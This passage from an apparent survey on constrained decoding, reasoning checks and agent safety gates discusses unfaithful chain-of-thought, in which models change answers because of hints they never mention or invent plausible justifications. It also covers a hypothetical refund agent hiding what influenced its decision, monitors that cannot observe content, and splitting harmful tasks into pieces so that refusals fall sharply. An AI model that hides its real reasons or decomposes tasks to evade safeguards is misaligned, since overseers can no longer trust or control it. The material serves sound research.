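3. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Under this grammar, the model can therefore solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.
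4. The path problem is one of the hardest in a larger class, NL. Researchers widely believe that NL contains problems outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every list of transfers.

Writing out the reasoning removes this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next step. The model can trace the money from account to account, writing down each account it reaches. In general, a suitably built model can simulate $t$ steps of any computer program by writing about $t$ tokens.

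Banerjee and colleagues therefore add the reasoning to the grammar. If $G$ describes the allowed answers and $R$ the allowed reasoning, the new grammar is

$$G_a \to R\,G$$

They prove that for any program that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry out the computation under such a grammar and end with an answer that $G$ allows.

The limit holds even for a decoder that samples perfectly from the allowed outputs, so it is separate from the way masking distorts probabilities. But it concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a real model may well handle a list of twenty transfers in one step. The proof also covers only grammars with a finite number of outputs, so the limit does not apply to a JSON format with a free-text reasoning field, which allows infinitely many. It also does not apply to a model that writes its reasoning before the grammar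 takes effect, as Claude does under Anthropic's output grammars.

### Reasoning first, grammar afterwards

The practical version of this idea is a decoder, also called CRANE. It lets the model write freely until the text contains the start marker `<<`. It then masks every token the grammar forbids until the end marker `>>`, after which the model may write freely again.

Banerjee and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which variables replace the names and numbers. The model has to write a formula, and a solver checks whether the formula is equivalent to the reference solution. These are the percentages of correct formulas for four of the nine models:

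| Model | No reasoning, no grammar | Grammar only | Free reasoning, no grammar | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Compared with answering freely but without reasoning, the grammar alone lowered accuracy for only one of the nine models, by one point. Both methods did worse than CRANE because they left out reasoning. CRANE also beat free reasoning, partly because it prevented many syntax errors. In a second test, models translated English statements into formal logic. Llama-3.1-8B got 32% right with free reasoning, 39% with a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments, and 46% with CRANE.

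CRANE does not guarantee a valid answer. With QwQ-32B, 12% of its outputs still contained no valid formula. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, point out that the model puts its answer between the markers only because the prompt tells it to. When the model tries to end its text, their own method, In-Writing, makes it add a short JSON object with the final answer. An earlier version also switched to JSON at the first opening brace, which often cut off the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with ordinary numbers, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% with the earlier version and 93.4% with the final one.

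In-Writing scored higher than CRANE on seven of eight models, for example 59% against 33% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic. Some of the gap may come from differences in scoring. Nguyen and colleagues took CRANE's results from the original paper but graded their own by hand, accepting answers that rounded or divided differently from the reference solution.

### How much accuracy a format costs

The belief that formats harm reasoning comes largely from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). It reported that strict formats such as JSON lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks but could raise it on classification, where a fixed list of answers helps. The models tested are now obsolete, and Nguyen and colleagues found errors in the prompts. In one prompt, the instruction to choose from "four" answers was followed by a list of seven. The worked examples for a puzzle about swapped objects came from an unrelated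 quiz.

More recent measurements differ on the size of the loss and its cause. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, with four formats. It separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. For the six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask by 1.6.

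*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing the JSON grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In a later paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm at all if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Let $x$ be the prompt, $R$ the reasoning written so far, $Y^*$ the correct answer and $Z_t$ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. If the grammar allows $Y^*$, masking changes its probability to

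$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ \ge\ P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

because no $Z_t$ is larger than 1. In one of their tests, Qwen3.5-9B had to join the last letters of several names. With the same reasoning each time, masking the final answer raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%.

The inequality is correct, but it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. When an output does not parse, Lee and colleagues instead search it for the answer, and for the mathematics problems they use another model to judge whether the answer is right. Suppose a model writes the correct number in broken JSON without a mask, and the wrong number in valid JSON with one. Lee and colleagues would record a loss from masking, while Nguyen and colleagues would record no change. Which score matters depends on whether the software that receives the answer can process broken JSON.

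Other results are just as mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. It also cites a paper by Ray in which strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested how well models write JSON records, which requires little reasoning. Enforcement raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered the score of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

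The loss may be disappearing in stronger models. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with enforced JSON than with free text. But a combination of model and format can still fail badly. GPT-5.4-nano gained about 2 points on mathematics with enforced JSON and lost 59 with enforced XML, so developers have to test the combination they plan to use.

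Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. In-Writing reports that Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.7% of GSM8K problems when it reasoned inside a JSON field, compared with 93.4% when it reasoned freely and then wrote the JSON. Reasoning inside the JSON sometimes worked better, as with Qwen3-8B on the last-letters task (78.4% against 74.0%).

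### The free part has no guarantee

When the grammar takes effect only after the reasoning, its guarantee covers only the answer. The refund agent could write that the customer returned the goods when nobody has received them, and then produce a valid "approve".

The answer may not match the reasoning. In an example from *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model's text ends with "The final answer is $52,500", but the JSON object after it contains the answer 52. The correct answer was 25,000. The decoder had checked only the form of the object.

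The grammar in CRANE's theorem has a similar gap. Its reasoning part is a string of symbols, each standing for the state of a computation at one moment. The theorem shows that a suitable model can write the right sequence, but the grammar allows the symbols in any order, including orders that no real computation could produce.

A protocol can exclude more by restricting the reasoning steps themselves. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their later paper that such a restriction helps only if it removes more bad reasoning than good, which is usually impossible to know in advance.

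### Reasoning steps with types

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) checks reasoning steps using the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns evidence for A into evidence for B. Proof assistants such as Lean use this correspondence to check proofs by checking types.

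Perrier's type system is much simpler than Lean's. It has types for numbers and for a few units, including dollars ("usd") and "count" for numbers of things. Each reasoning step has to fit a schema, such as:

- Extract-Number: $\text{String} \to \mathbb{Q}$, which takes a number from the problem.
- Compute-Add: $\mathbb{Q} \times \mathbb{Q} \to \mathbb{Q}$, which adds two numbers. Similar schemas cover multiplication and division.
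- Therefore: $\mathbb{Q} \to \text{Answer}$, which states the result.

The model may add or subtract two numbers only if they have the same unit. Multiplying by a dollar amount gives dollars. The model may not divide by a dollar amount, which also rules out some correct reasoning, such as dividing $20 by $5 to find how many tickets a customer can buy.

The system works as follows:

1. GPT-5 writes its solution as a small program that lists the numbers in the problem with their units, the operations and the answer.
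2. Software builds a graph in which each number points to the operations that use it, and each operation points to its result.
3. The software computes several scores. The evidence validity rate (EVR) is the share of steps whose inputs fit the schema. The unit validity ratio (UVR) is the share of operations with valid units. A third check tests whether a path leads from the numbers in the problem to the answer.
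4. A gate accepts or rejects the solution on the basis of these scores.
5. The system repeats this three times per problem and returns the most common answer among the accepted solutions. If it has accepted none, it gives no answer.

One of Perrier's examples concerns a man named Joseph, who spent $500 in May and $60 less in June. The question is how much he spent in total. The model produced this program:

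| Line | Content | Unit check |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 500 usd | |
| $v_2$ | 60 count | |
| $t_1$ | $v_1 - v_2 = 440$ | fails: dollars minus count |
| $t_2$ | $v_1 + t_1 = 940$ | passes |
| answer | 940 | |

Both operations have two numbers as inputs, so the EVR is 2/2. Only one operation has valid units, so the UVR is 1/2. A path leads from the two given numbers to the answer. The loose gate ignores units and accepts the program. The strict gate requires a UVR of at least 0.8 and rejects it, although the answer, 940, is correct. The only mistake was the label on the 60. If the model had written "60 usd", both gates would have accepted the program.

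### A well-typed wrong answer

Now suppose the model gets every unit right but overlooks the word "less". It computes $500 + 60 = 560$ for June and $500 + 560 = 1{,}060$ for the total. The strict gate accepts this program too, because every step adds dollars to dollars, the arithmetic is correct, and a path leads from the given numbers to the answer.

This is because, under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a program proves only the proposition that its type expresses. The type of Joseph's total is "an amount in dollars", so any dollar amount satisfies it. To exclude 1,060, the type would have to specify that the result is the sum of two months' spending and that the second month was $60 cheaper. Someone would have to translate these conditions correctly from the English text, which is the step the model got wrong.

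Other errors can pass in the same way, such as copying a number incorrectly, leaving out a month or answering a different question. Units as coarse as "count" catch few mistakes, since they let a program add six baskets to twenty apples. The strict gate also lets through some badly typed steps, because a solution with five operations still reaches the threshold of 0.8 if one mixes units.

Perrier tested the system on 199 problems from GSM8K:

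| | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Required EVR | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Required UVR | none | 0.80 |
| Path from the given numbers to the answer | required | required |
| Consistent numbers | not required | required |
| Problems with at least one accepted solution | 140 | 112 |
| Problems answered correctly | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Accepted solutions with the right answer | 511 of 586 | 471 of 514 |

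In most of the failures, the system gave no answer. But 43 of the 514 solutions that passed the strict gate (about 8%) had the wrong answer.

For comparison, GPT-5 answered 19.6% of the problems correctly when it had to answer without any reasoning. This is a weak baseline because it leaves out both the typed steps and the reasoning, so most of the improvement might come simply from letting the model work through the problem. Even the solutions that Perrier's strict gate rejected were right 42.4% of the time, more than twice as often as the baseline. A fairer comparison would be with ordinary written reasoning. *SAT* (Huang, Bai et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, solves 95.1% of GSM8K problems that way.

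Perrier also reports that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 35.7% when the system took its answer from all solutions instead of only the accepted ones. This drop is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because 762 of the 1,200 solutions (63.5%) were correct. Three attempts at each of 199 problems should have produced only 597 solutions, so these counts must come from a larger set.

The results are better evidence that the checks can separate good solutions from bad ones, since 91.6% of the solutions that passed the strict gate were right. Perrier also tried forcing every step into the required form while the model was writing, but accuracy fell to 48.9%. Letting the model write with looser guidance and rejecting bad solutions afterwards worked better.

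### VeryTrace: checking steps against the problem

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, check the reasoning against conditions taken from the problem. Their system describes reasoning as a series of states. A state $s_t$ records the current values of all variables, for example that May's spending is 500. Each step uses a set of premises $P_t$ and produces a new state and a claim $\varphi$:

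$$\sigma_t(\text{type}_t, s_t, P_t) = (s_{t+1}, \varphi_{t+1})$$

There are four types of step. COMPUTE evaluates an expression, ASSUME introduces a premise from the problem, DEDUCE draws a logical conclusion, and CONCLUDE states the final answer.

The model under test first writes its reasoning in ordinary language. A second model then reads only the problem and lists its facts, its assumptions and the constraints that a solution must satisfy. It doesn't have the reasoning, so it cannot leave out a constraint to make a faulty solution look valid. Another call to this model translates the reasoning into the formal steps, and the system checks them:

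- Each step may refer only to facts from the problem and to earlier claims.
- Constraints must hold in every state or, if they describe the goal, in the last one. A program checks those written as formulas, and a language model judges the rest.
- A program repeats the calculations in COMPUTE steps and compares the results.
- A language model judges the ASSUME and DEDUCE steps and whether the final answer follows from the claims.

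If a check fails, the first model gets a report identifying the faulty step and can revise its reasoning. In Joseph's case, the system might extract the constraint `june == may - 60`. The mistaken value of 560 would then fail a mechanical check, but only if the second model had read the word "less" correctly.

The largest gains were in planning tasks, where a robot has to find its way through a grid without hitting obstacles. The reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which also ran the checks, solved 60.3% of these tasks alone and 89.3% with VeryTrace. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its score rose from 25 to 27. A simpler method, in which the model writes questions to check its own draft, reached 26. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 1 to 8, but the stronger Qwen model wrote the error reports.

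The share of checking done mechanically depends on the subject. Programs checked 80.7% of the calculations in the AIME solutions but only 2.8% in a test about family relationships, where a language model had to judge almost everything. The mechanical checks improved the AIME score, which fell back from 27 to 25 when Zhong and colleagues replaced them with a model's judgment.

The checks are still too unreliable for a guarantee. On a separate set of GSM8K solutions with known errors, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. It also checks a translation of the reasoning, and the translation can contain mistakes. After five failed attempts, it returns the model's latest answer anyway, whereas Perrier's system returns nothing if no solution passes. An application that needs verified answers would have to discard the answers VeryTrace returns after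 five failures.

### State machines that control how long a model thinks

Some systems use an automaton to guide a model's reasoning without checking whether the reasoning is correct. One of these, SAT, by Huang and colleagues, is designed to make the reasoning shorter. Reasoning models often use thousands of tokens on easy problems, and many of those tokens go to repeated checks. SAT's automaton has a state for normal reasoning and three others, called FAST, SLOW and SKIP.

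After each line, a small separate model estimates the probability $v_t$ that the reasoning will lead to a correct answer. The difficulty is $r_t = 1 - v_t$. If the last few difficulty scores are all below 0.2, the automaton moves from normal to FAST, and if they are all above 0.6, it moves to SLOW. If the difficulty stays very high in SLOW, the automaton moves to SKIP, which encourages the model to finish. SAT then adds a tag to the model's input to prompt the corresponding kind of step.

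SAT's automaton writes labels as instructions to the model, whereas the automaton in a gate reads labels. No part of the system checks whether the model's next step follows the instruction, so the model can write a long digression in the FAST state without breaking any rule that SAT enforces. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model follows instructions.

SAT still used 25.1% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, averaged over nine models and five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose partly because fewer solutions hit the limit of 16,384 tokens before reaching an answer. But some results got worse. On AIME 2025, for example, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, a loss of three problems out of 30.

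## Whether conforming reasoning describes the computation

A program that checks reasoning steps reads only the text that the model wrote. Developers usually want to know how the model reached its answer, and to get from the text to the answer's origin they need an argument with two premises:

1. The written reasoning conforms to the protocol.
2. The written reasoning is what produced the answer.
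3. So the process that produced the answer conforms to the protocol.

Enforcement establishes only the first premise. Perrier calls a well-typed trace a certificate of "computational faithfulness", but the type checker never examines the model's computation, so the certificate also depends on the second premise.

Suppose the refund agent has to quote the policy, list the facts and then decide. A customer mentions being a friend of the company's director, and this makes the model approve a refund it would otherwise have rejected. It then quotes the policy, lists the facts and writes "approve". The text conforms to the protocol even though it doesn't mention the friendship that changed the decision.

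### Valid steps, wrong answer

Sometimes the reasoning and the answer visibly conflict. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a testing framework used to generate 1,200 puzzles about the timing of events. A puzzle might give the facts "A is after C" and "B is during C" and ask whether A is after B. The model must list steps, each stating how two events relate, and then answer "YES" or "NO". A solver checks whether each step follows from the facts.

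The right answer in this example is "YES", but some models write only valid steps and then answer "NO". The two smallest of the eight models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer after only valid steps in about 8% and 9% of puzzles. A gate that checked each step would have accepted all of these. Some of the lists of steps may have been incomplete, because the solver does not require the steps to settle the question. Zhou and colleagues found long lists that only rephrased the given facts, after which the model had to guess.

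More often, a model gave the right answer after at least one invalid step. This happened in 28% of puzzles for a 14-billion-parameter model, 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12.2% for GPT-5-mini and 7.8% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are weaker evidence, because the answer may not have depended on the invalid step. The models also wrote the list after thinking freely, so it may be a report on an answer they already had. The same is true whenever a developer applies a grammar to the output but not to the thinking.

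### How researchers measure faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Most tests of faithfulness change something and observe the effect on the answer.

One method changes the reasoning. For a question $q$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, *LIFT* (2025) replaces step $i$ with a different statement, which gives the reasoning $r^{(i)}$, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

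$$\text{Faithfulness}(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

A score near zero means that the change made no difference. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of this kind, in which they cut the reasoning short, added mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains that if the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant that corrupts one step and deletes all the later ones, because they might still contain the correct value.

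The other method adds a hint to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

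1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. If the model switches to that answer, the hint counts as influential.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning openly relies on the hint.

The models switched in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key and 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

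These rates depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which combined keywords with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Its rate for Qwen3.5-27B was 98.9%, compared with 68.3% using Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. But under both classifiers, every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

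Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study that traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support a given answer.

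### Few steps change the answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps without altering any text. They stopped the reasoning after each step, let the model continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first had no effect. The second, which led it to a wrong sign, raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

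Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes this chance by more than 10 percentage points. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. A step can matter without meeting this definition if the model would have worked out the same intermediate result in any continuation.

They also had Qwen3-1.7B judge 100 anecdotes about people's behavior, with and without a hint suggesting a verdict. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, so in most cases the hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began.

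Readers usually can't tell from the text which steps matter. Du and colleagues trained models to find the consequential steps in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions with a correct one. A protocol that requires a self-check can therefore ensure that the model writes one, but not that the check affects the answer.

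A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was faithful either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) separate a step's dependence on the earlier steps that logically support it from its dependence on everything else the model wrote. They treat the second part's share of the total as a measure of unfaithfulness, and found no consistent relationship between that share and whether the answer was right.

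### Checklists that do not determine the result

Most of these experiments used free text. The closest test for fixed formats is *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks all require an intermediate structure from which a simple rule computes the final decision. For example, a model that grades a chemistry answer first fills in a checklist of true-or-false items, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true ones.

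The researchers changed an entry in the structure and asked the model for its decision again. If $C(m)$ is the decision that follows from a structure $m$, $y$ the model's original decision, $m^*$ the edited structure and $y^*$ the new decision, a model passes the strict test when

$$C(m) = y \quad \text{and} \quad C(m^*) = y^*$$

These are the results for the two largest of the 12 models:

| Task and structure | Llama-3.1-70B: decision matches its own structure | Llama-3.1-70B: also matches after the edit | Qwen3-235B: decision matches its own structure | Qwen3-235B: also matches after the edit |
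|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with a checklist | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking with sub-questions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking a statement with a table query | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output with a trace of its variables | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

On three of the four tasks, the edit lowered the average result by roughly 20 points. The drop was especially large where a strong model could solve the task without the structure. Qwen3-235B can predict a program's output directly from the code, and seems to have done so when the edited trace contradicted the code. This is a sensible way to get the right output, but it means the trace did not determine the answer.

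Stronger instructions helped little. When Somov and colleagues told the models to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3-8B's result on the program task stayed at 30%. Having the model pass the structure to a tool that computed the decision worked much better. In most of these tests, the gap shrank to less than 3 points.

With the tool, ordinary code computes the decision from the checklist. How the model filled in the checklist is still unknown. It may have settled on a grade first and then ticked the boxes that add up to it.

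*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026) trained small models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that software can execute. For the faithfulness tests, the models also had to state the answer themselves. One dataset contained familiar school mathematics problems with redefined symbols, so that "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". When software executed Qwen3-4B's graphs under the new definitions, 44% of the results were correct. Of the answers the model stated itself, 0.2% were correct and 42% matched the answer to the original problem.

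Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model recalled memorized answers. The model may instead have worked through its own graph with ordinary arithmetic, which would also explain why the two percentages are so close. Either way, a correct graph did not describe how the model got its answer, even though training had rewarded answers that matched the executed graph.

### When the text has to carry the computation

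The second premise is close to true for some tasks. They need more serial work than a language model can do before it writes a token, so the model has to keep intermediate results in the text.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a small model similar to GPT-2. One of its tasks amounts to tracking five objects through a series of shuffles, with 60 possible arrangements. The model receives the whole series and then writes the arrangement that results from each shuffle. Researchers widely believe that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve this task for arbitrarily long series with a fixed number of layers unless it writes intermediate steps. By writing these steps, the model learned to track series with 100 times as many shuffles as it had layers.

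To test whether the model used the written arrangements, Zhang and colleagues divided the shuffles into groups, trained the model on series that each used a single group, and tested it on series that mixed groups. A model that had learned a shortcut from the list of shuffles should fail this test, because its training included no mixed series. The model made no errors, which suggests that it reads the last arrangement from its own text and applies the next shuffle to it.

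They also found the automaton inside the network, which computes each transition from the current state stored in the text. In the last layer, they could assign 90% of the neurons to particular arrangements. Series that led to the same arrangement activated the same neurons, and series that led to different arrangements activated different ones, with nearly 100% accuracy on both measures.

This model was trained on nothing else, and its written steps were exactly the states the task requires. Evidence from language models is similar but less clear. In tests by Du and colleagues, solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier problems often had none. Šekrst cites a study in which answers depended more on the written steps when problems needed more computation.

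A refund decision probably needs little serial computation, so this argument doesn't assure us that the agent's written reasoning affects the decision. Stronger models can also do more computation before they write anything. Across three Qwen3 models, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 25% for the smallest to 39% for the largest.

### Does a fixed format make reasoning more faithful?

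No experiment settles whether conforming reasoning describes the model's computation. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks, once with free reasoning and once with fixed-format reasoning, and measure faithfulness the same way for both. Somov and colleagues tested only fixed structures, and Young tested only free reasoning.

Training on a format can help models pass the strict test that Somov and colleagues used. Senatorov and colleagues edited the graphs and applied the same test. On competition mathematics, the models passed in 1.7% of cases when they had only seen examples of the format, 21.4% after supervised training and 40.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also brought smaller gains on two other datasets. On the problems with redefined symbols, the pass rate was exactly zero throughout. Because the training also rewarded agreement between graph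 and answer, the format alone may not explain the gains.

Asking for a format seems to have less effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports two tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 classified the sentiment of sentences. When the model had to explain why each step was necessary, the measured necessity of its steps rose only slightly, from 14.1% to 15.4%. A prompt to go through the sentiment indicators one by one raised measured necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

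A developer can also try to enforce the second premise. *CASE* (2026) uses both training and masking while the model runs, so that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Unlike a grammar, which restricts wording, this method restricts the path that information takes. But even if the answer depends entirely on the text, the text can leave out why the model wrote it.

### What holds without the second premise

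Some guarantees hold even if the reasoning doesn't describe the model's computation. If a program checks every step of a proof and takes the answer from the last step, the answer follows from the assumptions however the model found the proof. The same applies to a graph that software executes. But the model's reasons can't be inferred from the text. For example, a company might forbid its refund agent to mention a customer's nationality in its reasoning, and the agent can obey this rule while still treating customers differently by nationality. To detect that, the company has to change the nationality in otherwise identical requests and compare the decisions.

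Guarantees on tool calls also hold whether the agent's reasoning was faithful, invented or missing, because they concern what the agent does. The only requirement is that the gate takes its evidence from the approval button and the tools' results, not from the model's text.

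## Following the protocol and being safe

A gate can guarantee that no payment comes before an approval, but the payment can still be harmful because the gate checks only labels, which leave out most of what happened.

### Conformance and semantic safety

Let $b$ be a behavior, meaning everything that happens in one run, including the wording of messages, the data in each call, and the effects on people and records. The labeling map $\lambda$ turns a behavior into the sequence of event labels that the automaton reads. $L$ is the set of label sequences that the protocol allows, and $H$ is the set of behaviors that cause one of the harms the protocol was meant to prevent. Then

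$$b \text{ conforms} \iff \lambda(b) \in L, \qquad b \text{ is semantically safe} \iff b \notin H$$

An agent can follow the protocol and still do harm, and it can break the protocol without doing harm. The refund to a thief who has the customer's password follows the protocol but is harmful. In Sikaroudi's airline test, the agent sometimes changed a booking without the required "yes", but the booking still ended up as the customer wanted.

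A gate guarantees that $\lambda(b) \in L$. This implies safety only if no harmful behavior has an allowed label sequence. Now suppose that a harmful behavior $h$ and a harmless behavior $g$ get the same labels, so $\lambda(h) = \lambda(g)$. Then

$$\lambda(h) \in L \iff \lambda(g) \in L$$

because both sides are about the same sequence. Every automaton over these labels therefore allows both behaviors or forbids both. More states, a stack or a first-order formula would not help, since the label sequence would still be the only input. Random decisions would not help either, because the gate would block both behaviors with the same probability.

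The developer can forbid the shared sequence and lose the harmless behavior, allow it and accept the harm, or change the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that forbids the shared sequence. The monitor receives a label for each step but not the content the agent reads, so it can take certain tools away after the agent reads untrusted text, but it has to do this whether or not the text contains an attack.

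Control engineers face the same limit in factories and other machinery. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015) defines two sequences of events as "lookalike" if they are identical after the unobservable events are erased. The controller has to respond to both in the same way.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, apply the idea to AI agents. They call a rule observable if any two traces that look the same to the monitor either both obey the rule or both break it. In their model, a network event records the destination, method and size of a request but not the bytes sent. Two runs can therefore leave identical traces while only one leaks secrets, so "leak no secrets" is not observable. Neither is "act without malicious intent". Their theorem is that a monitor which can only allow or block events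 enforces exactly the observable safety properties. However, the theorem assumes the link between these conditions and enforcement, which has to be proved separately for each monitor.

Even full access to the model would not remove the limit. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers a monitor that reads every token in the agent's context and all of the model's internal activations. Suppose an account is frozen in one world and open in another, and the agent has not looked it up yet. The context is the same in both worlds, so the monitor can do no better than chance at telling them apart. To catch a forbidden payment at this point, the gate itself has to look up the account.

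### Consent, emails and steps that add up

A customer who answers "yes, but not that one" has refused a change, but Sikaroudi's keyword test gives the message the same label as a plain "yes". Adding detail to the protocol's steps after a confirmation cannot fix this, because the label the automaton receives doesn't record the refusal.

Emails have the same problem. Suppose the refund agent may email a customer once it has verified the customer's identity. One email contains a receipt, and another contains a different customer's home address. If the label records only that the agent emailed a verified customer, the protocol cannot allow the first email and block the second.

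Permitted steps can also do harm in combination. *No Attack Required* (2026) gives the example of an agent that grants an outside collaborator permission to edit a document and then publishes the document. Together, these permitted steps let the outsider change text that the public can read. Unlike in the other two cases, the labels here may well be good enough. An automaton that reads both events could forbid publishing while an outsider has edit access, but nobody had written that rule.

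Better rules do not help if the steps happen in separate sessions, each with its own gate, because each gate then checks only a harmless part of the sequence. Language models that judge requests for themselves have a similar weakness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of harmful tasks. When the experimenters split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate session, the models refused only 5.5% to 16.6%.

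*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. This happens when the capability requires several others at once. For example, an agent that can read the customer database but can't send anything outside the company could leak the data by passing it to an agent that can send emails but can't read the database. A company that runs both agents therefore needs a gate that covers their joint trace.

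### Four meanings of "semantic"

Researchers use the word "semantic" for several kinds of checks, and a guarantee about one kind says nothing about the others.

| What "semantic" refers to | Example of a rule | How far a program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of code | The program never divides by zero | With proof for types and some errors, but not for behavior in general |
| Relations between data | The amount paid equals the amount approved | Fully, if the trace records both amounts correctly |
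| The meaning of free text | The customer agreed to this change | Only with a classifier, which makes errors |
| Consequences in the world | The money reached the person entitled to it | Only through stand-ins, such as a bank's confirmation |

ChopChop and AGDECODE, the decoders that check types and certain program errors, deal with the meaning of code. They can check particular properties, but no program can check every property of what code does. Franco and Gershenson show what this means for agents that write and run their own programs. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same thing as some dangerous program, however different the two look and whether or not anyone knows of the other program. Their argument runs as follows:

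1. Take a harmless program $p$ and a dangerous program $q$.
2. Build an agent that runs $p$ on an input $x$ and, if $p$ ever stops, runs $q$.
3. This agent runs a dangerous program exactly when $p$ stops on $x$.
4. A method that could predict this for every $p$ and $x$ would therefore solve the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no filter can inspect every program before it runs and correctly decide whether it computes the same thing as $q$. If memory, values and running time all have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, so answering it may take impractically long. A filter can still allow only a short list of programs that someone has checked, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

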